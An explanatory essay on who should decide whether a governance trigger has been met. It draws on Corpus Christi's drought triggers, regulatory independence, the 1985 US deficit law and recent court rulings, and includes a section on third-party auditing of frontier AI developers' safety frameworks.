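# Costs and failures of letting independent bodies decide whether a governance trigger has been met

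## What it means to decide that a trigger has been met

Many laws, contracts and company policies require someone to take a stated action if a certain condition is met. If a fish stock falls below a certain size, a ministry must cut the catch. If a reservoir falls below a certain level, a city must ration water. Such a condition, fixed in advance, is called a trigger. People write triggers because they expect to be tempted not to act when the time comes. Rationing is easy to promise in a wet year, and the people who write the rule hope the promise will hold in a dry year, when rationing is unpopular.

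Someone has to decide whether a trigger's condition has occurred. That decision is the determination, and whoever makes it is the decider. A decider who would bear the burden of the triggered action has an obvious reason to find that the condition has not occurred. A common proposal is therefore to give the determination to an independent body, meaning one that neither bears that burden nor takes instructions from those who do. But independent bodies have drawbacks and failures of their own, and there are serious arguments for leaving the decision with elected officials or the regulated firm.

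### Four steps

A governance trigger involves four steps, and different people can control each: setting the threshold, gathering the evidence, determining whether the evidence meets the threshold, and acting on that determination or overriding it. Overriding can mean refusing, delaying, redefining or waiving the action.

Corpus Christi, a city on the Texas coast with a large petrochemical industry, went through all four during a long drought. Under the City of Corpus Christi's *Drought Contingency Plan* (2025), the main triggers are based on the combined storage of the Choke Canyon and Lake Corpus Christi reservoirs, as a percentage of their full volume. Stage 1 restrictions begin below 40%, Stage 2 below 30% and Stage 3 below 20%. Another trigger, the Level 1 Water Emergency, is based on a forecast. It begins when the City Manager determines that the city is within 180 days of its total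 supply falling short of demand.

The thresholds were set through politics and negotiation. A 2001 order agreed between the city and the state's environmental regulator made combined storage the measure, and the city council adopted the current plan in March 2025. A reading, however bad, requires action only if someone has set a threshold for it. In January 2026 the reservoirs fell to 10% of capacity, the lowest level in their history, and the city declared no emergency. As the city pointed out in its bulletin *Historic Low* (2026), the plan required no specific change at that level.

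Some of the evidence comes from a state agency, the Texas Water Development Board, which surveys the lake beds. The city uses the results in its daily storage reports. The City Manager, whom the council appoints, decides whether the trigger has been met. The council is largely responsible for the action that follows. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the council voted 7–2 in May to give initial approval to a plan under which customers might have to cut their use by 25% in an emergency. The city announced the final approval later in *City Council Gives Final Approval of Level 1 Water Emergency Policies*.

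Even a correct and prompt determination might have had less effect than it appeared to. KRIS 6 News, a local television station, obtained a draft city presentation from that spring which described surcharges as possibly the only way to enforce cuts on commercial and large users in a Level 1 emergency. About ten large industrial customers had bought a permanent exemption from drought surcharges years earlier, for an extra 31 cents per 1,000 gallons. The city later said state law allowed it to cut off exempt users who failed to reduce consumption, but the draft left that in doubt.

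### Why a number does not settle the matter

A trigger based on a reservoir level requires the decider to use a good deal of judgment, even though it seems like the easiest kind to assess, with a set number, a gauge and a daily report.

Measuring how full a reservoir is requires an estimate of its capacity, and these estimates change with silt, survey methods and calculation. *Volumetric and Sedimentation Survey of Lake Corpus Christi* (Conyers, Holmquist and colleagues, 2026) puts that lake's capacity at 259,747 acre-feet (an acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep). It also lists earlier estimates, including 266,832 from a 1987 federal survey and 241,241 from the engineering firm HDR's 1991 recalculation of the same survey. For the other reservoir, the same team's *Volumetric and Sedimentation Survey of Choke Canyon Reservoir* (2026) includes a 1983 figure of 695,125. If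 the two lakes together held 190,000 acre-feet, they would be 19.8% full using the 1987 estimate for Lake Corpus Christi and 20.3% full using the 1991 one. Only the lower percentage would trigger Stage 3, even though the amount of water is the same.

Someone also has to choose when to adopt a new estimate. According to the City of Corpus Christi's *Daily Reservoir System and Pass-Thru Status Report* (2026), on June 24, 2017, the city began using a 2012 survey of Choke Canyon and a 2016 survey of Lake Corpus Christi.

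The decider has more discretion over timing. In December 2024, under an earlier edition of the plan, the city announced in *Combined Lake Levels Fall to 20% Capacity* that storage had reached the 20% mark. It expected to declare Stage 3 in the middle of the month, issue warnings until the new year, and begin issuing citations in January. Stage 3 began on December 16, according to *Stage 3 Water Restrictions could be lifted by next week* (Bishop, 2026). A short delay like this may be sensible because residents need notice, but a decider reluctant to act would behave the same way.

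A stage starts and ends at different levels. Stage 1 starts below 40% but ends only above 50%, so that restrictions don't switch on and off when the level fluctuates around a single threshold. Stage 1 was therefore still in force when Benitez (2026) reported the level on November 30, 2026, in *Local water supply hits 40.2% capacity*. If the level had been falling toward 40% instead, it would have called only for voluntary conservation.

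The hardest judgements come when the trigger is a forecast. Corpus Christi's *Water Supply Dashboard* once projected a Level 1 emergency for November 2026, assuming rivers would feed the reservoirs as they had in 2024. At a council meeting in March 2026, KRIS 6 News reported, officials showed five scenarios, which ran from an emergency in May to no emergency at all. By April, a draft had only one scenario, with an emergency in September. In between, the city had learned that it could not pump as much as it had hoped from a new well field, because state rules on salt limited what it could put into the river. In May, officials moved the date to December. In June, after rain, they moved it to September 2027, as Clow (2026) reported in *Recent rains push projected Corpus Christi water emergency back to September 2027*. A month later, WBAP reported in *Flooding Averts Corpus Christi Water Emergency*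 (2026) that flooding had averted the emergency.

The officials were responding to new information about rain, wells and pipelines, and none of this implies bad faith. But anyone who wanted an earlier or later emergency could have found a defensible assumption that produced one. The plan also lets the City Manager start or end any stage "when the City Manager deems necessary at any time". A numerical threshold narrows the range of determinations that a decider can defend, but it usually leaves more than one.

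### Four kinds of decider

The regulated party can itself decide whether a trigger has been met. It usually knows the most about its own operations, but it also bears the consequences if it decides yes. When a rule also requires it to publish the decision and the reasons for it, the arrangement is self-determination with disclosure.

A regulated party can instead hire an assessor, as companies hire auditors and bond issuers pay agencies to rate their debt. The assessor is a separate organisation with its own reputation to protect, but the party under assessment chooses and pays it. This arrangement is known as issuer-pays, after the bond market. It allows assessor shopping, in which a firm approaches several assessors and uses the most favourable.

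An independent public body does not bear the firm's costs, and the firm is not its customer. Drug regulators and nuclear safety commissions are the familiar models, though they vary in how fully they meet the definition of independence.

Last, the decider can be an elected or politically appointed official or body, such as a minister, a mayor or a council. Voters can punish them, directly or through whoever appointed them, for rationing water too early or for letting it run out.

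Real arrangements mix these types. The city council appoints Corpus Christi's City Manager, who also heads the administration that sells the water. An engineering firm under contract to the city would be a hired assessor. If the state's environmental regulator decided, the decision would rest with a public body outside the city, though perhaps one that answers to politicians of its own.

### Independence on paper and in practice

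Suppose Texas created a drought commissioner who served a fixed six-year term, could be removed only for misconduct, and was funded by a levy that the council did not control. The commissioner would have formal independence, meaning independence written in law. But if the commissioner telephoned the mayor before every declaration and hoped to work for a refinery after the term ended, the office would have little actual independence, which is the degree to which a body decides in practice without direction from politicians or industry.

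Gilardi and Maggetti (2010), in *The independence of regulatory authorities*, show how researchers measure formal and actual independence. For formal independence they read statutes: how long the agency head serves, who appoints and can dismiss the head, whether politicians can overturn decisions, where the budget comes from, and who controls staffing. For actual ("de facto") independence they look at conduct, such as how often staff move between the agency and the bodies it should be independent of, how often the two are in contact, and how partisan the nominations are. They score independence from politicians and from the regulated industry separately. An agency can resist ministers and still give way to industry, or the reverse. A body is usually said to be captured when its decisions consistently favour an interest other than the public one it was set up to serve. Formal independence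 is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence, so a law that creates an independent decider does not guarantee that it will act independently.

### Two ways to be wrong

A decider can make two kinds of error. It makes a miss when it decides that the trigger has not been met but it has, and a false alarm when it decides that the trigger has been met but it has not.

| | Trigger really met | Trigger not really met |
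|---|---|---|
| **Decider finds it met** | Correct: the city rations while rationing can still help | False alarm: residents lose their lawns and factories cut output for nothing |
| **Decider finds it not met** | Miss: the city goes on using water it will soon need | Correct: life goes on as normal |

An override is a different failure from a wrong determination. If a city correctly declares an emergency but then declines to ration, its mistake is failing to act on the declaration, and a better judge of whether the trigger had been met would not have helped.

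When the evidence is doubtful, reducing one error usually means accepting more of the other. A little arithmetic shows why the identity of the decider matters here. Let *p* be the probability, on the evidence to hand, that the trigger has been met. Let *M* be the harm from a miss and *F* the cost of a false alarm, each compared with getting the answer right. Finding the trigger met carries an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*F*, and finding it not met carries an expected cost of *pM*. It is better to find the trigger met whenever

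*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If a miss would do nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the decider should act once the probability that the trigger has been met passes 10%. But even an honest and careful decider can set the wrong bar if it doesn't feel the two harms in that proportion. If it feels all the harm of a false alarm but only a ninth of the harm of a miss, because most of that harm would fall on other people, the two errors will look equally bad to it and the bar will rise to 50%. A body that is blamed for every miss but bears none of the harm of false alarms will set the bar far too low.

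Counting the errors afterwards is harder than the table suggests. If the floods that rescued Corpus Christi had come in October 2026, a few weeks after an emergency declaration, many residents would have called the declaration a false alarm. But the trigger was a forecast shortage, and the forecast might have been sound when the declaration was made. Successful action can also remove the evidence that it was needed, because if rationing works, the shortage never arrives.

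### Why AI developers' policies raise the question

Since 2023 several leading AI developers have written triggers for themselves in safety frameworks, which are published policies that tie dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. For example, if tests show that a model could meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon, the developer must add stronger security and monitoring. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in the *International AI Safety Report* that these frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds and that no standardised external audits of compliance exist. The evidence can also be uncertain. In 2025 several developers either reported early warning alerts or could not rule out that new models had crossed a threshold, and they applied heightened safeguards as a precaution. In February 2026 Anthropic announced that it had determined that its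 model Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, with a caveat about how confidently it could rule this out. Had it decided otherwise, Anthropic would have had to make a detailed case that it had dealt with the risks of models pursuing misaligned goals.

### Three positions

Supporters of an independent decider argue that whoever bears the costs of action will demand too much evidence before acting, so someone who does not bear them should decide whether the trigger has been met. Supporters of elected officials answer that this decision is rarely purely factual. They argue that it also allocates costs between industries, households and generations, so whoever makes it should answer to voters. A third group would let the regulated firm decide and publish its decision. They argue that the firm has the knowledge, that outsiders are slow or poorly informed, and that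 publication exposes a bad decision to customers, courts, journalists and regulators.

The camps differ partly over values, but also over facts, and older industries have left a record on most of these:

1. Do independent bodies become too cautious, because a miss brings them more blame than a false alarm? Drug approval provides the longest-running test.
2. Do safety regulators stay independent of the industries they watch? Nuclear power and offshore drilling have both put this under strain.
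3. Can an assessor judge honestly when the assessed firm chooses and pays it? Auditing and credit rating bear on this directly.
4. Do governments act on an independent finding when acting is expensive? If they override it, independence at the determination step buys little. Public budgets and fisheries offer repeated trials.
5. Does outside certification lead a firm to take less care of its own safety?
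6. Does independence, formal or actual, improve regulatory results at all?
7. How has self-determination with disclosure performed where governments have tried it?
8. Who now makes the determination for frontier AI models, and how much of the older evidence carries over to them?

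## The case for an independent decider

The case begins with what economists call time inconsistency. Someone can have good reason to make a promise and later have good reason to break it, even though their priorities haven't changed.

The classic account is Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). One of its examples is a flood plain where society would do best if nobody built houses. But once the houses exist, the government's best option is to protect them with dams and levees, despite the expense. The government may announce in advance that it will never build any, but people who understand its position won't believe it, so they build their houses and the government then builds the levees. Patents pose the same problem. Once an invention exists, the public gains most if anyone may copy it, so a government that decided each case afresh would never protect a patent,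 and inventors who foresaw this would invent less.

The general argument uses a two-period model in which people make choices in the first period based partly on what they expect the government to do in the second. A government that waits until the second period picks the best policy given those choices, but ignores how expectations of that policy influenced them. Waiting gives the same result as planning ahead only if expectations did not affect people's choices or if those choices did not affect welfare. The government in this model is neither selfish nor short-sighted, and everyone agrees on the goal. Stokey (2003) pointed out in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years* that the surprise was finding the problem even in a society of identical households.

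Kydland and Prescott's remedy was a rule fixed in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that such a rule can set out different responses to different circumstances. A trigger is a rule of this kind, but someone has to decide which circumstances have arisen. If the party the rule was meant to bind makes that decision, it regains much of its discretion. Supporters of an independent decider therefore go further than Kydland and Prescott, who argued for rules rather than for independent bodies.

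### What the decider counts

Time inconsistency can trouble even a decider who cares about everyone. Most deciders also have interests of their own, which makes things worse.

Suppose a chemical company promises to shut down a plant if a certain fault appears. Shutting down would cost the company 10 and prevent harm worth 50, of which the company would suffer 5 and its neighbours 45. When the fault appears, the company compares the cost of 10 with its own share of the harm and finds that the trigger has not been met, even though shutting down would be better for society overall.

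Society should want a shutdown once the fault is more than 20% likely to be real. Unless the company bore more than a fifth of the harm, it would not want one even if it were certain the fault was real, so better evidence would not change its decision. It can avoid a shutdown without lying, by ordering another test or adopting a narrower definition of the fault, much as Corpus Christi's officials could have defended several forecasts of the same water shortage.

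Such a company can still gain by making the promise. Suppose the fault has a one in ten chance of ever appearing, and the promise wins the company a permit worth 3. On average, keeping the promise would cost it 1 and save it 0.5, so the promise is worth making. But by the time the fault appears, the company already has its permit, and keeping the promise would cost more than it saves. Neighbours who can work this out will not believe the promise and will oppose the permit. The company may therefore gain by handing the determination to an outsider, because people can then believe the promise.

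An independent body pays neither the 10 nor the 5, and the law can require it to count the whole 50. Making the company liable for all the harm would also correct its calculation, but only if it could pay, and a court would still have to decide afterwards whether the trigger had been met.

### Promises that governments cannot make alone

In *The Regulatory State and its Legitimacy Problems* (1998), the political scientist Giandomenico Majone applied the argument to elected governments. He wrote that politicians have little reason to pursue policies that will succeed only after the next election, and that no parliament can bind its successor, so their long-term promises are hard to believe. Giving a decision to a body outside their control makes those promises more credible.

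Majone suggested that the need for credibility was probably the main reason politicians delegate. They may also want to save time or avoid blame. Majone saw merit in both ideas, but thought neither explained why European governments had delegated so rarely in the past and so often by the 1990s. Another explanation is that politicians lack expertise, but they manage to write very detailed tax laws, and they can hire experts.

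Majone's leading example is public utilities. Nobody can move a water network or put it to another use. Once investors have paid for one, politicians can please voters by holding prices below what it costs to run and replace, and investors who expect this will not build. Between 1907 and 1922, nearly thirty US states set up utility commissions. Majone cites historical work arguing that they did so to stop cities, which had regulated the utilities until then, from driving investment away. His pollution example is closer to a safety trigger. If several countries agree to fine polluters, each will be tempted to go easy on its own firms, and the others may not be able to tell. Supervision by the European Commission makes the agreement more believable.

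The utility commissions protected companies from politicians, whereas in the chemical plant example the public needs protection from a company. A body that is well designed for one of these jobs may be poor at the other.

In *Policy credibility and delegation to independent regulatory agencies*, Gilardi (2002) tested whether governments delegate to make their policies more credible. The study covered 33 regulators of electricity, telecoms, financial markets, food safety and medicines in seven western European countries. Gilardi scored each regulator's formal independence from 0 to 1, using 21 indicators. Direct regulation by a government scored 0, while Oftel, then Britain's telecoms regulator, scored 0.74.

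If Majone was right, governments should delegate more where they most need to reassure investors. Regulators of markets did have more formal independence than regulators of food and medicines. Regulators were also more independent in countries with fewer "veto players", meaning parties or institutions that can block a change of policy. This fits the theory, because promises are already fairly safe where many players can block change. But Majone had also expected more delegation in economies more open to foreign trade and investment, and Gilardi found no such link. The best version of the model explained just under half of the variation in independence.

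This evidence gives only partial support to independent deciders for safety triggers. Majone thought his argument applied to social regulation, which includes health and safety, as well as to economic regulation, but Gilardi's results went against this. Governments seem to have used independence more to reassure investors than to commit themselves to protecting the public, although the British and Swedish medicines agencies scored about 0.7. Formal independence also tended to be greatest where few veto players could block a change in the law, which is where a government can more easily take that independence away. Why governments delegate is also a separate question from whether delegation improves regulatory results.

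### Firms that judge themselves

Recent proposals for AI rest more on conflict of interest. The fullest, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), calls for outside experts with access to confidential information to check developers' safety claims and practices. Developers decide when a model is too dangerous to release while racing to build more capable models and win customers. Deadlines can push their safety teams to narrow a test or sign off early. Outsiders may also notice problems that a close-knit team has convinced itself to overlook. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and its US counterpart, which found safety problems that developers then fixed before release. These tests are good evidence that outsiders find problems, but weaker evidence about who should make the determination, which in those cases stayed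 with the developers.

Supporters also want consistency across firms. When each firm judges its own triggers, the same test result can lead one to add costly safeguards and another to carry on. Customers can't easily tell the two firms apart, so the careful one bears a cost that its competitor avoids. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams et al., 2025) notes that some developers define acceptable risk partly by reference to what competitors have already released. One firm's lenient finding can then lead others to accept more risk. A single decider, or several working to a common standard, would limit this.

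The last argument for an independent decider is public trust. Outsiders can do little to check a developer's claim that a model is below a danger threshold, and publishing all the evidence could help people who want to steal or misuse the model. An auditor can examine the evidence in confidence and publish a conclusion. Homewood and colleagues argue that people are more likely to believe an independent reviewer than a company's own staff, though the research they cite comes from ordinary auditing. Careful firms may also want their competitors checked, because a scandal at one company can damage trust in others. Brundage and colleagues observe that after the 2008 scandal over contaminated milk in China, distrust spread from company to company and lasted for years.

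### What auditors would need to see

The two proposals differ in scope. Homewood and colleagues discuss compliance reviews, in which an outsider checks whether a company has followed its own safety framework, but not whether the framework's thresholds are good. Brundage and colleagues would also have auditors judge the company against regulations and industry best practice. Their audits would cover the whole company, because an auditor can learn little about a riskier internal model by examining a well-controlled public one.

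The least demanding compliance review relies on interviews with executives and documents such as organisation charts and board minutes. A reviewer could use these to confirm that a committee exists to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, but could hardly tell whether it decided correctly. More thorough reviews would add internal reports, then staff interviews, and finally technical evidence, including test results and the models themselves.

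Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) by how much confidence each audit justifies. The costs are the proposal's rough estimates.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can examine | What the auditor could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of a model, some with safeguards off; a few internal documents and key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–600,000 |
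| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the models' inner workings; samples of training records; records of decisions; staff across the company | Secret training runs; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models in full, and any system, process or decision | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
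| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. In January 2026 they considered AAL-1 achievable and expected AAL-2 to be achievable by the middle of the year. They guessed that AAL-3 would be achievable in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, if serious investment began soon.

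At AAL-1 the auditor takes most of what the company says at face value, and even at AAL-2 the auditor assumes that the company is not actively deceiving anyone. If a conflict of interest might lead a developer to hide evidence that a trigger has been met, only the two highest levels offer much protection. The lower levels are better suited to a developer that discloses its evidence but interprets it too favorably. In the chemical plant example, the company could get the result it wanted just by interpreting the evidence favorably, so the cheaper, lower-level audits might still help a good deal.

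### The costs its supporters admit

A reviewer with access to a company's security systems or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) can leak what they see or become a target for thieves. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions such as supervised reading rooms and logs of which files a reviewer opens. Reviews also take up the time of managers, lawyers and engineers. Some of that work is the same whatever the company's size, so it may be too much for small developers.

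A reviewer who wants to keep a large client may pass a company that has broken its own rules, which gives everyone false comfort. A mistaken finding of non-compliance can also unfairly damage a company. Employees may not speak openly to reviewers for fear of retaliation or legal trouble. A company's thresholds may also be too vague for an outsider to tell whether it has crossed them. OpenAI's first safety framework, from 2023, described its own risk thresholds as "speculative".

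### What has to hold

The case holds only if the decider is competent. Homewood and colleagues rated six kinds of possible reviewer, and none scored high on both AI expertise and experience of compliance reviews. The big accounting firms know how to run a review but know little about frontier models, while specialist AI testing organisations know the models but have little experience of compliance reviews. Mixed teams could help, but Brundage and colleagues put the specialist workforce at only a few hundred people.

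The decider must also stay independent. Majone himself warned that people given delegated powers may not share the aims of those who delegated them. In AI, many of the experts own shares in the companies they would assess, and testing organisations depend on developers' goodwill for access to the next model. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from holding shares in a company they audit. They also want to move away from letting companies choose and pay their auditors, but do not yet recommend a replacement.

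Finally, someone has to act on the determination. Homewood and colleagues include an option in which a bad review delays nothing. In another, the company holds back some releases until it has fixed certain key areas, but it can first choose which of the reviewer's findings it agrees with. In the chemical plant example, an independent finding that the fault is real doesn't change the company's costs, which are still 10 for shutting down and 5 for ignoring the finding. The company will comply only if openly defying the finding adds more than 5 in fines, lost customers or the loss of its permit.

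## The case for leaving the decision to elected officials

The chemical plant example treated the harm of 50 and the cost of 10 as known. People who want elected officials to decide whether a trigger has been met reply that those two numbers are often in dispute. An independent body has no special knowledge of how many job losses are acceptable to save one life, or how much people should pay today to protect people who are not yet born.

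### When a risk is "acceptable"

Suppose two engineers agree that a dam has a one in 1,000 chance of failing each year, and that a failure would kill about 20 villagers. One thinks this risk is acceptable. The other would drain the reservoir, although local farmers depend on it. More measurements won't settle the dispute, because the engineers already agree on the size of the risk. If a law requires the owner to drain any reservoir that poses an "unacceptable" risk, whoever decides whether the risk is unacceptable is also weighing the villagers' safety against the farmers' income.

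Values matter even when the trigger is purely factual. In a 1953 article, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one must judge that the evidence is strong enough, which depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Similarly, evidence can supply the probability *p* in the formula for when to find a trigger met, but someone has to decide how much weight to give the harm from a miss and the harm from a false alarm.

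Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses at all. They can report a probability and let others decide what to do. On this view, experts would tell a minister that there was a 30% chance that a trigger had been met, and the minister would decide whether that was enough. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that settling on a probability also means accepting a claim on incomplete evidence. He was right, but a minister who hears "30%" still has far more left to decide than one who hears "the trigger has been met". The role of values is therefore a better reason to divide the work between experts and politicians than to give all of it to politicians.

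### Who can be voted out

A decision on whether a trigger has been met can close a factory, cut a benefit or raise a bill. Supporters of leaving that decision to elected officials argue that the people affected should be able to remove whoever makes it. Voters rarely dismiss an official directly, but they can replace a president or a government that has the power to do so.

Private bodies are less accountable to voters than public ones. A legislature can cut an agency's budget or abolish it, and a minister can often replace its head. But neither appoints the partners of an accounting firm, who also have duties to their clients and co-owners. A government can withdraw the firm's licence, but it may hesitate if few other firms can do the work.

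Voters can punish officials only for errors they notice, which weakens this argument. A false alarm is often visible at once, while a missed trigger may do its harm long after the official has left office. Elected officials therefore face the short-term pressures that led Majone to favour delegation. The argument is also about who has the right to decide, which is separate from who decides well, and research on regulators has not found that political accountability improves regulation.

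### The deficit law of 1985

The United States tried both kinds of decision-maker in a law that tied automatic spending cuts to a forecast. In fiscal year 1985 the federal deficit reached $212 billion, or 5.1% of GDP. That December, Congress passed the Balanced Budget and Emergency Deficit Control Act, usually called Gramm-Rudman-Hollings after its Senate sponsors, as part of a bill to raise the federal debt limit.

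The act set a maximum deficit for each year rather than reducing the deficit directly, according to *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Lynch, 2011). The maximum fell from $171.9 billion in 1986 to zero in 1991. In most years, if the forecast deficit exceeded the maximum by more than $10 billion, the President had to cancel enough spending to remove the whole excess. Half the cuts would come from defence and half from other programmes. Social Security, Medicaid and several other programmes were exempt, so the rest faced deeper cuts. Senator Phil Gramm later said the sponsors had never wanted the cuts to happen, but had wanted the threat of them to "force compromise and action".

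Two budget offices began the determination each August. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) works for the President, and the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) works for Congress. Their directors forecast the deficit, averaged their figures where they differed, and sent a joint report to the Comptroller General, the head of the government's auditing agency. The Comptroller General reviewed it and issued a separate report. The President then had to order exactly the cuts in the Comptroller General's report, without recalculating them.

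The House of Representatives had insisted on the Comptroller General because it expected OMB to favour the President. The office looked independent on paper, since its holder served a 15-year term that Congress could end early only for reasons such as disability, inefficiency or neglect of duty.

Mike Synar, a congressman who had voted against the act, sued within hours of its signing. In *Synar v. United States* (1986), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia rejected his claim that Congress had given away too much of its power. Congress had chosen the targets and prescribed many of the assumptions, so the Comptroller General only had to find and predict facts, not decide what price was fair or what served the public interest. But the judges did not consider this task trivial, and wrote that the discretion involved in assessing and predicting facts was "one of the reasons we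 consider it important to elect our Chief Executive".

They struck down the Comptroller General's role on other grounds, and in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Five justices reasoned as follows:

1. Congress may make laws but may not carry them out.
2. Only Congress could start the process of removing the Comptroller General, apart from retirement at 70, so the Comptroller General would be subservient to Congress.
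3. The Comptroller General had to interpret the act, judge the facts that determined how it applied, and give the President a binding instruction. That is carrying out the law.
4. Congress had therefore kept control of a task that the Constitution denies it.

The act's defenders had called the Comptroller General's task essentially mechanical. The majority disagreed, and differing forecasts soon supported its view. Two months after the ruling, the General Accounting Office (1986), the Comptroller General's own agency, forecast economic growth of 2.8% for 1987, while CBO forecast 3.2% and OMB 3.7%.

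Justice White dissented. He thought Congress had written such precise criteria that little policy choice remained, so it made sense to choose someone nonpartisan who would not let politics affect the calculations. White also stressed that the majority's ruling was narrow. The majority had not said that the President must be able to dismiss the decider at will, and had objected only that the Comptroller General depended on the wrong branch of government.

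Under the act's fallback for this situation, Congress itself would vote on the cuts. According to the Cyclopedia of Congressional Budget Law's *Bowsher v. Synar*, the House passed a resolution ten days after the ruling to restore the 1986 cuts, and the resolution became law. Elected officials were willing to vote for cuts on the record, at least when those cuts were already under way.

### The President's forecasters

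By 1987 the act had no automatic enforcement, and its targets were proving hard to reach. Congress and President Reagan raised the 1988 target from $108 billion to $144 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. They also restored automatic enforcement by giving the determination to the director of OMB, whom the President can dismiss at will. The director had to consider CBO's report and explain any disagreement with it, but the two offices continued to make different economic forecasts.

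For fiscal 1989, the cuts would begin if the forecast deficit exceeded $146 billion. The Los Angeles Times reported in *Reagan Deficit Figures Low, Panel Reports* that the Congressional Budget Office estimated a deficit of $165 billion under Reagan's budget, $30 billion more than the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) estimated. In October 1988, a few weeks before a presidential election, OMB's *Final OMB Sequester Report to the President and Congress for FY 1989* (1988) put the deficit below $146 billion after that year's legislation, so no cuts followed. The deficit turned out to be about $153 billion. An error of that size is ordinary in budget forecasting and doesn't show that the forecast was dishonest.

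In April 1989 the new Bush administration and congressional leaders agreed on a plan to meet the 1990 deficit target of $100 billion. The plan would produce a deficit of $99.4 billion on the administration's assumptions but $119.4 billion on CBO's, according to Blum (1990), in *Current Status of the Bipartisan Budget Agreement and the Congressional Budget Resolution*. The cuts began above $110 billion, so the choice of forecaster decided whether the plan would avoid them. Blum, who worked for CBO, added that the negotiators had generally admitted that their economic assumptions were too optimistic.

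The plan also delivered only about $9 billion of the $28 billion in savings it promised. Some of the savings came from moving revenue or spending into a different year, or from taking the Postal Service out of the budget. Congress then missed its October deadline and automatic cuts took effect, but CBO credited them with only $3.4 billion. Senator Ernest Hollings, one of the law's sponsors, told the Los Angeles Times (1989) that politicians were using it "as a shield to hide behind".

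By March 1990 CBO expected a deficit of $159 billion, mostly because of the cost of rescuing failed savings and loans. The final figure was about $221 billion, so an independent forecaster would have been badly wrong too. But in April 1989 it would probably have found that the trigger had been met, when the elected side's forecast showed that it had not.

It is harder to show that the trigger itself made OMB optimistic. *Government Forecasts and Budget Projections*, a US Treasury paper, found no systematic bias in either office's short-run forecasts for fiscal years 1976 to 1986, almost all of which were made before any cuts depended on the result. The Congressional Budget Office noted that by early 1990 the administration was predicting faster growth than almost all private forecasters. We would expect this if the trigger had changed OMB's incentives, but a few years of forecasts can't prove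 that it did.

By October 1990 the deficit was too large for optimistic forecasts to hide. OMB forecast a deficit of $147.3 billion for fiscal 1991, against a target of $64 billion. The law required cuts of 34.7% in defence programmes and 31.6% in other non-exempt programmes. Bush and congressional leaders instead agreed on a five-year, $500 billion plan to reduce the deficit, and replaced the system.

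The new law capped the spending that Congress approves each year, and required Congress to pay for new tax cuts or benefit increases. Deficit targets remained, but they now moved with the economic forecast. Under the old system, a recession or a banking crisis could trigger cuts even if Congress had done nothing wrong, which gave everyone a reason to want an optimistic forecast. The new triggers depended mainly on laws that Congress passed. OMB still decided whether the triggers had been met because of *Bowsher*, though the legislators who negotiated the law complained that OMB had not always shown "complete objectivity". They suggested that Congress write CBO's estimates into law if OMB abused its power.

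Accountability did little to prevent misses here. Both parties gained from a low deficit forecast, and voters had no easy way to tell whose forecast was better. But the 1990 agreement was roughly what Gramm had wanted from the threat of cuts, and only elected officials could have negotiated it. An independent body might have forced a decision earlier, but it could not have stopped Congress from changing the law, which is how politicians have escaped other budget triggers too.

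### What US law now allows

In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer protection law, because keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. One of the two, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled for the President by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had let Congress protect the commission's members from dismissal.

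Chief Justice Roberts's opinion relied mainly on constitutional text and history, but it also made the accountability argument. Roberts wrote that people should know whom to blame and fire when officials use power badly, and that "the diffusion of power carries with it a diffusion of accountability". He added that agencies protected from the President remain subject to politics and often become more subservient to Congress. The justices in *Bowsher* had made a similar point about the Comptroller General.

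The Congressional Research Service, in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), concluded that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will. Justice Sotomayor objected in her dissent that the Constitution never mentions removal by the President, and that the ruling unsettled practice going back to 1887.

On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports that the administration lost because it had not let the governor argue her case before dismissing her. The Court based the exception on a tradition of independent monetary policy that began with the country's first national banks. Economists usually defend independent central banks with the time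 inconsistency argument instead. A new safety agency with the same commitment problem could make that argument but would have no such history. The dissenters asked why only monetary policy should qualify. The law firm Jones Day noted in *SCOTUS* (2026) that it is still unclear how far the Federal Reserve may use executive power while its governors have this protection.

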